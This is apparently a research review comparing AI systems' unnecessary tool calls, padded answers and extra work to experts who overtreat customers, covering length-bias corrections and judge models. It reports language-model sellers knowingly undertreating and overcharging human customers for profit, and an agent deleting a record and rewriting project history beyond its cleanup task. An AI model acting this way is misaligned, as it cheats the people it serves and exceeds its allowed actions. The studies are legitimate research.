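Suppose a check repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of correct ones. On hard questions, where the first answer is correct 60% of the time, the check raises accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. On easy questions, where the first answer is correct 97% of the time, it lowers accuracy by about 1 point, because there are few mistakes to repair and many correct answers to spoil. The check stops helping once the first answer is correct about 94% of the time.

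*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) counted how often a reasoning model, R1-32B, changed its answers between right and wrong on graduate-level science questions. The model answered 41.4% correctly with a limit of 2,000 tokens and 55.6% with 10,000. At 16,000 tokens its accuracy fell to 53.1%, and by then it was changing nearly three correct answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected. The first 8,000 additional tokens clearly helped, and the later fall was small, about five questions of 198.

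More reasoning also helps only if it adds correct information. In *CaveBench* (2026), models judged physical experiments from images. On the same 200 questions, higher effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests this is because a model that studies an image longer notices more details but may misread them. Similarly, a second calculation by the same method will often repeat the first one's mistake.

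Agents that check their own work can miss what matters to the user. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort settings, it checked its work almost twice as often at the highest. On tasks that it failed at both, it checked somewhat more often at the highest. Sun and colleagues also describe a task that required GLM-5.2 to clean up a software project. Its lower-effort run passed. At maximum effort, it checked more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that it should have kept.

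Tools can also raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones. Zeng and colleagues found that access to Python raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 11.9% to 62.9% on school word problems it usually got wrong without the tool, but lowered it from 98.0% to 86.5% on those it usually got right. Some of both changes would appear even if the tool did nothing, because the researchers seem to have sorted the questions using the same attempts they later compared against, and lucky or unlucky attempts tend not to repeat. But accuracy across all the questions still fell, from about 85% to 83%.

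Zeng and colleagues blame the fall in accuracy on the clutter that unnecessary calls add to the model's context. This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.2, which lost 4.3 points on easy questions. It made only 0.10 calls per question, so at most a tenth of the questions involved a call. To account for the loss, the calls would have had to turn right answers into wrong ones on more than four in ten of those questions. The instructions for using the tool may have lowered accuracy even when the model never called it.

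## Does the model know that the extra was unnecessary?

The overtreating mechanic in the standard theory has examined the car and knows that it needs only oil. If an AI system that does too much resembles her, its excess is knowing oversupply. But it may instead have misjudged what the task required (mistaken diagnosis), or training may have left it with a habit that it follows whatever the task requires. The three explanations make different predictions:

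| Explanation | Information about need inside the model | If the extra stops paying | If the need becomes clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing oversupply | Correct, and affects the decision | Excess falls | Little change |
| Mistaken diagnosis | Wrong or missing | Little change | Excess falls |
| Trained habit | Possibly correct, but hardly affects the decision | No change without further training | Little change |

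Here, a model "knows" that extra work is unnecessary if its internal numbers distinguish tasks that need the work from tasks that don't, and this distinction affects what the model does. This doesn't require awareness. A model can also misjudge some tasks and knowingly do unnecessary work on others, just as a mechanic might misjudge some engines and knowingly replace others that work fine.

Economists separate intent from error in human experts by keeping the problem the same and changing what the expert stands to gain, for example by mentioning that the customer is insured. Researchers studying language models can also repeat a question a thousand times and read the model's internal numbers.

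### Tool calls that don't follow the need

Zeng and colleagues had a model attempt school word problems and AIME problems 1,024 times each without a tool, and used the share of correct answers to measure what it could already answer. They then gave the model a Python interpreter, ran each problem eight more times and counted the calls to the interpreter.

Tool calls hardly became rarer as the share of correct tool-free answers rose, so they did not closely follow need. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no call on questions they got right less than 20% of the time.

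Zeng and colleagues conclude that models underestimate what they can do alone and overestimate how reliable tools are. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time without a tool and 96% with one. If each call carries a penalty of 5 percentage points, a gain of 1 point doesn't make the call worthwhile. But if the model estimates these accuracies at 70% and 100%, the call seems to add 30 points, so the model makes it despite the penalty.

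This would explain the unnecessary calls, but Zeng and colleagues measured only how often the models were right and how often they called the tool, not the models' estimates of their own ability. A model that estimates its ability accurately but calls the tool out of habit would produce the same flat pattern.

They also tried to correct the supposed misjudgement with preference training. From repeated attempts at school word problems, they built pairs of answers to the same question, one with few calls (typically none or one) and the other with many, and trained the model to prefer the first. Average calls fell by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model that had already learned to use Python through reinforcement learning, but by only 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. The effects also differed between tests:

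| Model and test | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool-32B, school word problems | 2.5 | 0.5 | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2024 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2025 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, school word problems | 2.2 | 1.6 | 86.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

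ReTool-32B dropped most of its calls on easy problems but kept more of them on hard ones, so it may have become more selective. The AIME tests are small, so the changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

The training pairs taught the model which action to prefer, not how often it was right. The result therefore does not prove Zeng and colleagues' claim that a model makes fewer unnecessary calls once it judges its own knowledge accurately. A mechanic rewarded for fitting fewer engines may fit fewer without getting better at diagnosis. The training shows that unnecessary calls are easy to reduce on school problems, which is equally consistent with habit or misjudgement as the cause.

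### Reading need from the model's internal state

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests directly whether a model knows when a tool call is unnecessary. The researchers wrote calculations, factual questions and procedures to trace step by step, each at three levels of difficulty. One easy factual question is to name the capital of France, while the hard ones are about invented places or events, so the model can answer them only by looking them up.

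The researchers first had six Qwen3 and Llama models answer tasks without tools. If a model failed a task, they labelled the tool as needed for that model on that task. They then recorded the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it has computed after reading the task but before writing its first word. They fitted a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the tool is needed.

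The probe was fitted on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among tasks of the same difficulty, it was still right 83% to 96% of the time, so it wasn't just telling easy tasks from hard ones.

The title's claim that models "already know" is stronger than this evidence supports. An x-ray can show that a tooth doesn't need a filling, but only to someone who has learned to read x-rays. Here, the probe extracted the information after being trained on 900 correctly labeled tasks. Its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information when deciding whether to call a tool.

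The model could also report much of what the probe found, at least when asked. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability it gave to "no" as a measure of need. They then steered it towards or away from a tool call by writing the first sentence of its response. At about 0.76 calls per task, it got 87.1% of tasks right when they based the steering on its own answer and 90.4% when they based it on the probe. Without steering, it made 0.94 calls per task and got 89.2% right.

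The probe may partly respond to surface features such as long numbers or unfamiliar names, and the researchers don't rule this out. That would weaken the claim that the models can assess themselves, but a long number is still a good reason to use a calculator. More seriously, the signal was weaker on ordinary research questions. On six public sets of questions that can require web searches, probes fitted to each set ranked pairs correctly only 64% to 84% of the time.

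The two studies found the same behaviour but explain it differently. Zeng and colleagues say that models fail to perceive what they know, while *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* says that models fail to act on it. Only the second study measured information inside the models, and its result makes it unlikely that most calls on easy tasks happened because information was missing. Llama-3.3-70B made about two calls per easy task, although it could solve three quarters of these tasks without tools and a probe could classify 87% of all tasks correctly from the model's hidden state.

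### Why telling models to call less also removes needed calls

If a model used accurate information about need, telling it that calls are expensive should remove the least useful calls first. The researchers tested this by adding an instruction that tools are expensive and that the model should use them sparingly. These are the average changes across the six models:

| Difficulty | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy |
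|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 points |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 points |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 points |

Without tools, the models solved only about 16% of the hard tasks, so most of these tasks needed at least one call. The instruction still removed about one call for every three hard tasks. It seems to have made the models more reluctant to make any call, because it told them that calls were costly but not which ones were worth making. A mechanic who is told only that engines are expensive will likewise fail to replace some that need replacing.

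The researchers emphasise that each saved call reduced accuracy almost three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. But even a model that dropped calls at random would lose more accuracy on tasks it can't do without the tool, so this comparison alone doesn't show poor judgement. The loss of needed calls is better evidence of it. The models also cut calls more on easy tasks, which suggests that they weren't completely insensitive to whether a call was needed.

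The Llama models behaved differently. Llama-3.3-70B made fewer calls at every level and lost almost no accuracy, perhaps because it had been making nearly two calls per task and could drop one and still use the tool. A milder instruction, to use tools only if necessary, removed an average of only 0.06 calls per task across the six models.

Having a model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting did not reliably solve the problem. Qwen3-14B reduced its tool calls somewhat more selectively, but still skipped needed calls on hard tasks. Llama-3.3-70B described the calls it planned to make but never produced a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

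### Language models as sellers

In Erlei's market experiments, the seller always learns whether the customer has a minor or a major problem, so a wrong treatment cannot be the result of a mistaken diagnosis. In one set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, acted as the seller for human customers with real money at stake, and was instructed to maximise the seller's payoff.

Claude never overtreated. Without verifiability or liability, it gave every customer the minor treatment and charged for the major one, so it undertreated every major problem. Under verifiability it couldn't overcharge, but it still undertreated every major problem. Under liability it provided the right treatment but overcharged everyone with a minor problem. The human sellers in Erlei's comparison were more honest, and only 15% to 20% of them chose to overcharge.

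Claude's behaviour changed with its stated objective. In markets where the customers were also language models, Erlei told some sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, and others to maximise their combined payoff. Under verifiability, sellers with the combined-payoff objective treated honestly, while those with the fairness objective still undertreated half of the major problems. Under liability, sellers with the fairness objective charged the honest price 98% of the time, while those with the combined-payoff objective overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging doesn't conflict with the combined-payoff objective, because it only moves money from the customer to the seller.

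*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 over 16 rounds. The table shows how often sellers undertreated and overcharged when customers couldn't recognise them from one round to the next. The last row comes from the 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, which had almost the same rules:

| Seller's objective | Undertreatment, no rules | Overcharging, no rules | Undertreatment, verifiability |
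|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 99.8% | 61.5% | 100% |
| Own payoff | 100% | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Total payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Human sellers | 73% | 79% | 53% |

Selfish GPT-5.1 sellers consistently chose the minor treatment, so practically none of their fraud was overtreatment. Overtreatment was most common under the fairness objective. In markets without rules, sellers with that objective overtreated about 22 percentage points more often when customers could recognise them than when they couldn't.

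The parameters of the game explain why fairness can lead to overtreatment. In single-round markets without rules, GPT-5.1 sellers with the fairness objective charged on average 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. At these prices, a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the minor treatment and the seller gains 2. If he gets the major treatment, both gain 2. Overtreating him makes the payoffs equal by wasting 4, and the seller earns nothing extra. The seller knowingly oversupplies, but to meet its fairness objective rather than for profit.

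It is also unsurprising that selfish sellers didn't overtreat. Without verifiability, overcharging is more profitable. Under verifiability alone, the models usually set a larger markup on the minor treatment, which makes undertreatment profitable. Neither study combined verifiability with liability, the one case in which sellers can defraud customers only by overtreating.

An experimenter could impose both rules and fix the prices at 3 and 8, so that the seller earns 1 more by overtreating a customer with a minor problem. In a second market, prices of 6 and 10 would remove that gain. If a model with a perfect diagnosis overtreated only in the first market, it would be acting like the mechanic in the theory.

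Some of the fraud earned Claude no extra profit. After Claude received data on how people had played, it set prices of 4 and 8 under verifiability, which gave it a markup of 2 on each treatment. It still undertreated every customer with a major problem, although it would have earned the same by curing them.

The instructions may also have encouraged dishonesty. They described a game with a single round and, in the markets without human customers, included directions to stay in character and find a strategy. Cheating in such a game shows that a model can knowingly provide the wrong treatment. But a chatbot that pads an answer has no price list or payoff in its instructions, so the experiments provide little evidence about why it pads.

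### When extra treatment is prudent

Human experts seldom have the perfect diagnosis that Erlei gave his sellers. Suppose a mechanic's test indicates that a car needs oil, but the test is wrong with probability *q*. A working car is worth 10, and fitting an engine costs 4 more than adding oil. If she gets only one attempt, fitting the engine is better when 10*q* is greater than 4, or when *q* exceeds 40%. At *q* = 50%, half the engines she fits will be unnecessary, even though she hasn't cheated anyone.

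If the driver can come back, she should usually try oil first. That costs 2, plus another 6 if the car still doesn't run, for an average of 2 + 6*q*. Fitting the engine at once costs 6. Ignoring the cost of the second visit, the engine is the better first choice only if *q* exceeds 67%. Extra treatment is therefore easier to justify when a mistake can't be undone, as may be the case for a patient with an infection that spreads quickly.

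Diagnostic uncertainty made sellers less efficient in the laboratory market of Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues. An uncertain expert may overtreat out of caution, undertreat by mistake, or use the uncertainty as an excuse. The Zurich dental study helped to separate these possibilities, because the recommendations changed with the patient's clothes even though the tooth was the same.

Some tool calls that look unnecessary can be prudent. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, a task counted as not needing a tool if the model solved it without one. But a model that solves a task six times in ten may have been lucky on that attempt, and a call that uses few resources would still be sensible. The 1,024 attempts by Zeng and colleagues are a better measure because they show how likely the model is to succeed. Researchers could combine the methods by testing whether a probe can predict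 that likelihood.

Caution is a poor justification for Qwen3-8B's tool calls on the easiest questions. The model answered these correctly more than 90% of the time without the tool, and Zeng and colleagues found that having the tool tended to lower its accuracy on such questions. Even if an extra step takes little effort, it isn't a sensible precaution unless it makes a correct answer more likely.

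### Which explanation fits which excess

Habit is the best explanation for unnecessary tool calls on easy tasks. The models contained information about whether a tool was needed, but their calls depended on it only weakly. The meaningless label that triggered web searches during maths problems is also evidence of habit. Mistaken diagnosis probably matters more for tasks that a model solves about half the time, where the probes were least accurate. It may also explain why some models don't call a tool on questions they usually get wrong.

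Coding agents show signs of both mistaken diagnosis and knowing overtreatment. They responded strongly to limits stated in the request but only weakly to facts in the project's files. They may have overlooked those facts, which would be mistaken diagnosis. But some agents edited working code even after finding that the reported error was gone, and missing information can't explain those edits.

Reasoning that continues after a correct answer also looks like habit rather than doubt. A model that doubted its answer to 2 + 3 might check it once, but probably not 12 times. Doubt should lead to more checking on hard problems than on easy ones, but two of the reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested gave more solutions to the easy ones.

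In all of these cases, the explanation with the least support is that the model knows the extra is unnecessary and supplies it anyway. The language models that sold treatments with a perfect diagnosis showed that they can act against a customer's interests, but the ones pursuing their own payoff undertreated or overcharged customers rather than overtreating them.

The cause of padded and over-elaborate answers is the least certain, because none of these experiments looked inside a model for information about what the reader needs. Mistaken diagnosis is an implausible explanation when the question is which planet is the largest, since one word is clearly enough. It is more plausible when the question is about a tenancy agreement, because the right length depends on what the tenant already understands. A chatbot often has only a sentence or two from which to judge that, whereas a mechanic can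 inspect the car.

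## What reduces excess without removing what was needed?

A garage could end overtreatment by refusing to fit engines, but drivers who needed one would leave with broken cars. Remedies for AI excess carry the same risk, because a model that learns to do less may also leave out something the user needed. The remedies change the expert's payment, the customer's information, or who makes the diagnosis:

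| What changes | Human experts | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Equal markups on all treatments | A reward that doesn't rise with length alone |
| Information | The customer learns what he needs before choosing | The rater learns what the user needs before choosing |
| Diagnosis | One expert diagnoses and another treats | One model does the work and another judges whether it was necessary |

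### Correcting the score for length

Researchers correct for length both when they evaluate finished models and when they train new ones. For evaluation, in 2024, Yann Dubois and co-authors introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. In simplified form, they fit this formula to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = quality advantage + *b* × difference in length.

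They then set the difference in length to zero and calculate how often the model would have won. Suppose the quality advantage is 0.2 and the model's longer answers add another 0.5. The raw win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or 67%, and the length-controlled rate is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or 55%. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adapts this method to votes in a French chatbot arena and corrects for formatting as well as length.

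The correction can remove too much because, if longer answers win by containing more useful information, the formula attributes part of that value to length. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't detect when both answers are longer than the user needed.

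To change what a model writes, developers have to correct the reward during training. The simplest correction is the flat penalty described earlier. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes a penalty of 0.001 times the answer's length among its comparisons.

The right size for such a penalty is hard to find. Suppose a long answer has 300 more tokens than a short one, and the reward model scores it 0.15 higher on simple questions, where the short answer is enough, and 0.35 higher on hard questions, where it isn't. As in the earlier example, 80% of questions are simple, a sufficient answer is worth 10, and reading the long answer subtracts 1 from the user's benefit.

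| Penalty per token | Penalty for 300 tokens | Simple questions | Hard questions | Average value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.09 | Long (overtreatment) | Long | 9.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | Short | Long | 9.8 |
| 0.002 | 0.60 | Short | Short (undertreatment) | 8.0 |

The highest penalty leaves users worse off than the lowest, although it produces the shortest answers. Even the middle penalty works only for hard questions that need about 300 extra tokens. If a question needs 500, the penalty totals 0.50, which exceeds the long answer's lead of 0.35, so the model learns to write the short answer.

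### Corrections that learn from data

Zhao and colleagues replace the flat penalty with a curve fitted to the reward model's own scores. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. They train a second, much smaller model to predict the first one's scores from length alone. In their experiments, the resulting curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.
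3. They continue training the reward model to match the raters' choices, but now also penalise any correlation between its scores and the curve. The two models take turns, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

They used the corrected reward model to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B by direct preference optimization. Its answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 under the ordinary reward model, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. A flat penalty reduced the average only to 227 tokens, and the win rate fell slightly.

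The curve depends only on length, so it doesn't account for whether a question needs a long answer. The correction also seems to have removed only the reward model's exaggeration of the raters' preference for longer answers. Judging by its accuracy figures, the corrected model scored the longer answer higher in roughly 57% of pairs, close to the raters' 58%. If the raters preferred longer answers because they didn't know what was needed, most of that preference remains in the corrected model.

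*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses counterfactual pairs, in which a language model rewrites an answer so that only its length or only its content changes. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word answer above a 150-word one. GPT-4o-mini then rewrites the longer answer in about 150 words without changing its meaning. If the rewrite scores below the other 150-word answer, the longer answer's lead came from its length.

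Kim and colleagues selected about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and made several such rewrites for each. In 47% of the pairs, most of the rewrites reversed the ranking. For those pairs, they trained the reward model to prefer the rival answer over the rewritten one. They also trained it to prefer original answers over versions of equal length with worse content, so that it couldn't succeed just by favouring short answers.

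A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the old, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Better judgement of content doesn't easily explain the improvement in win rate. When Kim and colleagues tested the new reward model on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, it agreed with them 49% of the time, up from the old model's 25%, but guessing would achieve 50%. On ordinary chat questions, accuracy fell from 72% to 49%.

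Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, teach the reward model to treat length as something a user can ask for. An ordinary reward model learns from two answers to one question. Theirs also learns from one answer paired with two versions of the question, as Cai and colleagues set out in this formula:

*P*(question 1 fits the answer better than question 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*1 − *r*2)),

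where *r*1 and *r*2 are the answer's scores under each question. For example, take an answer of 200 words that raters chose. It fits the plain question better than the same question with "in at most 150 words" added. A rejected answer of 90 words fits the question better with "in at most 100 words" added than without it. Because the answer is the same in both comparisons, the reward model can't succeed by favouring long answers. It has to compare the answer's length with the request.

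Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, reports that answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became 17% shorter and their win rate on quality rose from 42.5% to 64.3%. It also reports that ordinary reward models still matched raters' judgments about 60% of the time when the researchers removed the question or substituted an unrelated one. Scores that don't depend on the question can't measure whether an answer gave the user what they needed.

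These are the changes in length and quality, each compared with ordinary preference training in the same experiment:

| Correction | Tested by | Change in length | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | Zhao and colleagues | −11% | 58.6% | 57.7% |
| Fitted curve | Zhao and colleagues | −31% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| Counterfactual pairs | Kim and colleagues | −45% | 19.0% | 37.2% |
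| Response-conditioned | Cai and colleagues | −17% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The experiments used different models and opponents, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Results for ODIN, an older method, varied a lot with the setting. ODIN gives the reward model separate scores for length and quality, and uses only the quality score in training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, it shortened answers by 4% and left the length-controlled win rate almost unchanged. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, it halved the length, but the win rate fell from 19.0% to 12.2%.

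### When a correction removes what was needed

Average win rates can hide serious omissions on a minority of questions. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, looked for them by dividing their test data into length-sensitive questions, where people want detail, and length-neutral ones. They compared two existing corrections with their own, which scores quality and length separately and then uses the question to decide how much length should count:

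| Reward model | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive | Average answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Training data balanced by length | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Adjusted to the question | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

The two uniform corrections made fewer errors on length-neutral questions but more than twice as many on length-sensitive ones. The language model trained with ODIN showed the same pattern. When GPT-4o compared it with the ordinary model, it won more often than it lost on length-neutral questions (30% to 22%) but lost more often on length-sensitive ones (40% to 26%). The model that used the balanced data lost more often than it won on both kinds of question, while the one trained with the adjusted correction won more often on both.

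However, Bu and colleagues divided the data by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without independently establishing what each question needed. A question could therefore count as length-sensitive because its raters had a length bias. Zhao and colleagues report a similar loss but interpret it differently. Their correction lowered the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% when raters had chosen the longer answer, and they attribute the drop to the model no longer relying on a shortcut. We can't tell which interpretation is right without knowing which of the longer answers users needed.

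Fein and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by choosing a narrower goal. Length can affect a reward model's scores, as long as it never leads the model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. That works for school maths, where anyone can check the answer, but not for a letter of advice to a tenant.

### Telling raters what was needed

Better information can reduce both excess and omission without a length penalty. Raters who know whether a short answer is enough will prefer the long one only when it is needed.

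The developers in Luo and colleagues' study had this kind of information, and they were about half as willing to accept runs that contained excess. Someone first has to establish what is needed, as four dentists did for the patient in Zurich. That is expensive, but specialists only have to do it once per question, and raters can then use their decision to judge any model's answer.

A minimal sufficient answer is one way to record what was needed. Borisov and colleagues wrote one for each question in YapBench, but their score counts only the characters by which a reply exceeds it. A model that gave an empty reply to every question would therefore get a perfect score. Raters who use minimal answers also need to check that the model's answer includes everything in them.

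Paired tasks make that check automatic. Suppose a developer trained an agent on pairs like those of Luo and colleagues, in which one fact decides whether a precaution is worth taking, and gave one point for each correct decision. An agent that always took the precaution, or never took it, would earn one of the two points in each pair, and only an agent that responded to the fact would earn both.

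Users can also state the need themselves, as when a shop owner tells an agent to change only the address. Coding agents did much less unnecessary work when users did this. General instructions to do less are riskier, because they also led models to skip tool calls they needed. The user has to know the right limit, though, and a tenant who doesn't understand his contract can't say how many of its clauses the answer should cover. The model also has to follow the limit, and Cai and colleagues found that models trained in the usual way often ignored explicit instructions about length.

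### Paying an expert to find out

With equal markups, the mechanic has no reason to lie about her diagnosis, but she still has a reason to skip it. Bester and Dahm prove in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* that equal markups provide no incentive for any diagnosis that takes effort. At prices of 6 for oil and 10 for an engine, the mechanic earns 4 on either job. If a proper inspection costs her 0.5, she earns 3.5 by inspecting the car and 4 by guessing.

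The expert would inspect the car if her pay depended on whether the treatment worked. But in Bester and Dahm's model, only the customer knows whether it worked, as with a patient's pain, so her pay has to depend on his report. If he paid less after reporting a failure, he would claim that a successful treatment had failed. The contract therefore can't lower her fee for a reported failure, but it can require her to provide the major treatment at no extra charge if he reports that the minor one failed.

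With the usual costs of 2 and 6 and even odds, suppose the mechanic charges 7 for an engine, or 6 for oil with a free engine if the oil doesn't help. If delay costs nothing, her average earnings are:

| What the mechanic does | Calculation | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always fits an engine | 7 − 6 | 1 |
| Always tries oil first | 6 − 2 − 0.5 × 6 | 1 |
| Inspects the car and treats correctly | 0.5 × (6 − 2) + 0.5 × (7 − 6) | 2.5 minus the cost of inspection |

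She inspects the car if inspecting costs her less than 1.5. The driver has no reason to lie, because he pays 6 for the oil whatever he reports, and a second repair is worth nothing to him if the first one worked.

The arrangement works less well when delay is harmful. Suppose benefits and costs that come after a failed first treatment count for only 70% as much. Inspection is then worth up to 1.6 to the driver and mechanic together, but no contract of this kind can get the mechanic to spend more than 1.05 on it. If it costs 1.3, she won't inspect the car, although the two of them together would be better off if she did.

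Bester and Dahm compare such contracts to payment per case in medicine, including a proposal for a single price for bypass surgery that would cover any readmission within 90 days. An AI provider could similarly charge once per problem and keep working at no extra charge if the user reports that the first answer failed. The provider would gain nothing from padding, and it would cover the cost of the extra work if it had done too little at first. This should suit chatbots, because asking a follow-up question takes seconds, but it suits an agent less well if its first attempt might delete the only copy of a file.

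The contract also relies on the customer to notice a failure. A driver knows when his car doesn't start, but a tenant may not discover for a year that the answer left out his notice period. Until then he would report success, and the provider would earn more by omitting such details.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

In 1973, Darby and Karni considered separating diagnosis from treatment a remedy, because an expert who only diagnoses gains nothing from unnecessary treatment. The standard example is doctors prescribing drugs and pharmacists selling them. The experiment in Chinese hospitals described earlier supports their reasoning, because insured patients got more expensive prescriptions only from doctors who stood to profit from the sale.

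Bester and Dahm show that separation also solves the problem of costly diagnosis, however much delay costs. With the same 70% weight on anything that follows a failure, the driver could pay the two experts as follows:

| Outcome | Diagnosing expert | Treating expert | Driver pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Engine fitted at once | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Oil fails, then an engine | 0.8 | 9.2 | 10 |

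The driver pays 10 in every case, so he has no reason to lie. The experts can agree in advance to give him a fixed discount, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. The diagnosing expert averages 6 if she inspects the car, 4 if she always prescribes an engine and 4.4 if she always prescribes oil. She therefore inspects whenever inspecting costs less than 1.6, which is exactly when inspection is worth its cost. The treating expert has no decision to make, because the driver can see which treatment he provides.

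This result assumes that separating diagnosis from treatment costs nothing extra, which is false for a mechanic who has to open the gearbox to inspect it. It also assumes that the experts can't collude. Bester and Dahm note that if the treating expert could secretly pay the diagnosing expert to prescribe a treatment, the two would act like a single expert.

Asking several experts for a diagnosis works less well in theory. Bester and Dahm describe a 2003 model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which customers can get several opinions and each diagnosis takes effort. Competition doesn't produce an efficient result in this model, even when one expert diagnoses and another treats. However, the model concerns careless diagnosis rather than overtreatment, which can't occur because all treatments cost the same.

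### A second model with the same bias

An AI developer can separate the tasks by having a second model judge whether the first one's work was necessary, as in the experiment that penalised unneeded tool calls. But the second model could approve extra work without profiting from it if it has learned the same preference for thoroughness, perhaps from similar human ratings.

Suppose a model adds an unnecessary step to 30% of its tasks, and a judge wrongly approves 30% of unnecessary steps in general. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of tasks still contain an unnecessary step after the check. But the judge may tend to make the same mistakes as the model. If it approves 80% of the unnecessary steps this model adds, 24% of tasks still contain one, so the second opinion removes only a fifth of the excess.

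The judge's overall error rate would not reveal the problem. The judge could approve 80% of the unnecessary steps this model adds and only about 9% of other unnecessary steps, and still average 30%. Developers should therefore test a judge on the excess their own model produces, using cases where people have determined which steps are needed. They should also count how many necessary steps the judge rejects, because a judge could remove all the excess by rejecting every step.

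A judge from another company may be more independent, but in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, LLM judges from three companies all tended to favour longer responses. Giving the judge better information seems more promising. A judge told that the project runs only on recent versions of Python can reject a fallback for older ones even if it generally favours fallbacks. The judge probably also shouldn't see the first model's reasons for adding the step, just as a second dentist is more independent if she hasn't heard the first one's recommendation.

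### Measuring waste and omission separately

Researchers need to test whether each of these remedies reduces only the excess or reduces everything. They can do this by combining methods that the studies above used separately. They would first decide what the user needs, then change one fact so that the need changes, and give waste and omission their own scores.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "When is the last train to Leeds tonight?" and the chatbot has access to the timetable and service notices. In version A, the train runs normally at 23:10. In version B, a notice says that a bus replaces it and leaves at 22:50 from the car park. Before seeing any answers, several people who know the railway agree on the minimal answers:

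- Version A: "23:10."
- Version B: "A replacement bus leaves at 22:50 from the car park."

The researchers then run each version 100 times on every system they want to compare. For each answer, graders who don't know which system wrote it count the words that could go without loss and check whether any necessary fact is missing. They also record how often the answer to version A mentions replacement buses. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

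| System | Unneeded words, both versions | Mentions a bus in A | Omits the bus, its time or the stop in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 92 | 60% | 5% |
| With a flat length penalty | 12 | 5% | 35% |
| Trained on paired questions | 20 | 4% | 6% |

The flat penalty looks best by word count alone. To compare the systems fully, the researchers also need to know how often each version occurs and how much harm an omission does. Suppose buses replace the last train on one night in ten, people read four words a second, and anyone who misses the bus loses an hour. For every 100 users, the flat penalty saves 33 minutes of reading compared with the ordinary chatbot, but three more people miss the bus and lose three hours in total. Training on pairs saves 30 minutes of reading and loses about six minutes to missed buses.

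If users could fix an omission in a few seconds by asking again, the flat penalty would be the better choice. The researchers should therefore report both scores before combining them, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Measuring rare omissions would also take more than 100 runs. With 100 runs, a true omission rate of 5% could easily appear as 2% or 9%. Reliably distinguishing a 5% rate from a 6% rate would take about 8,000 runs per system.
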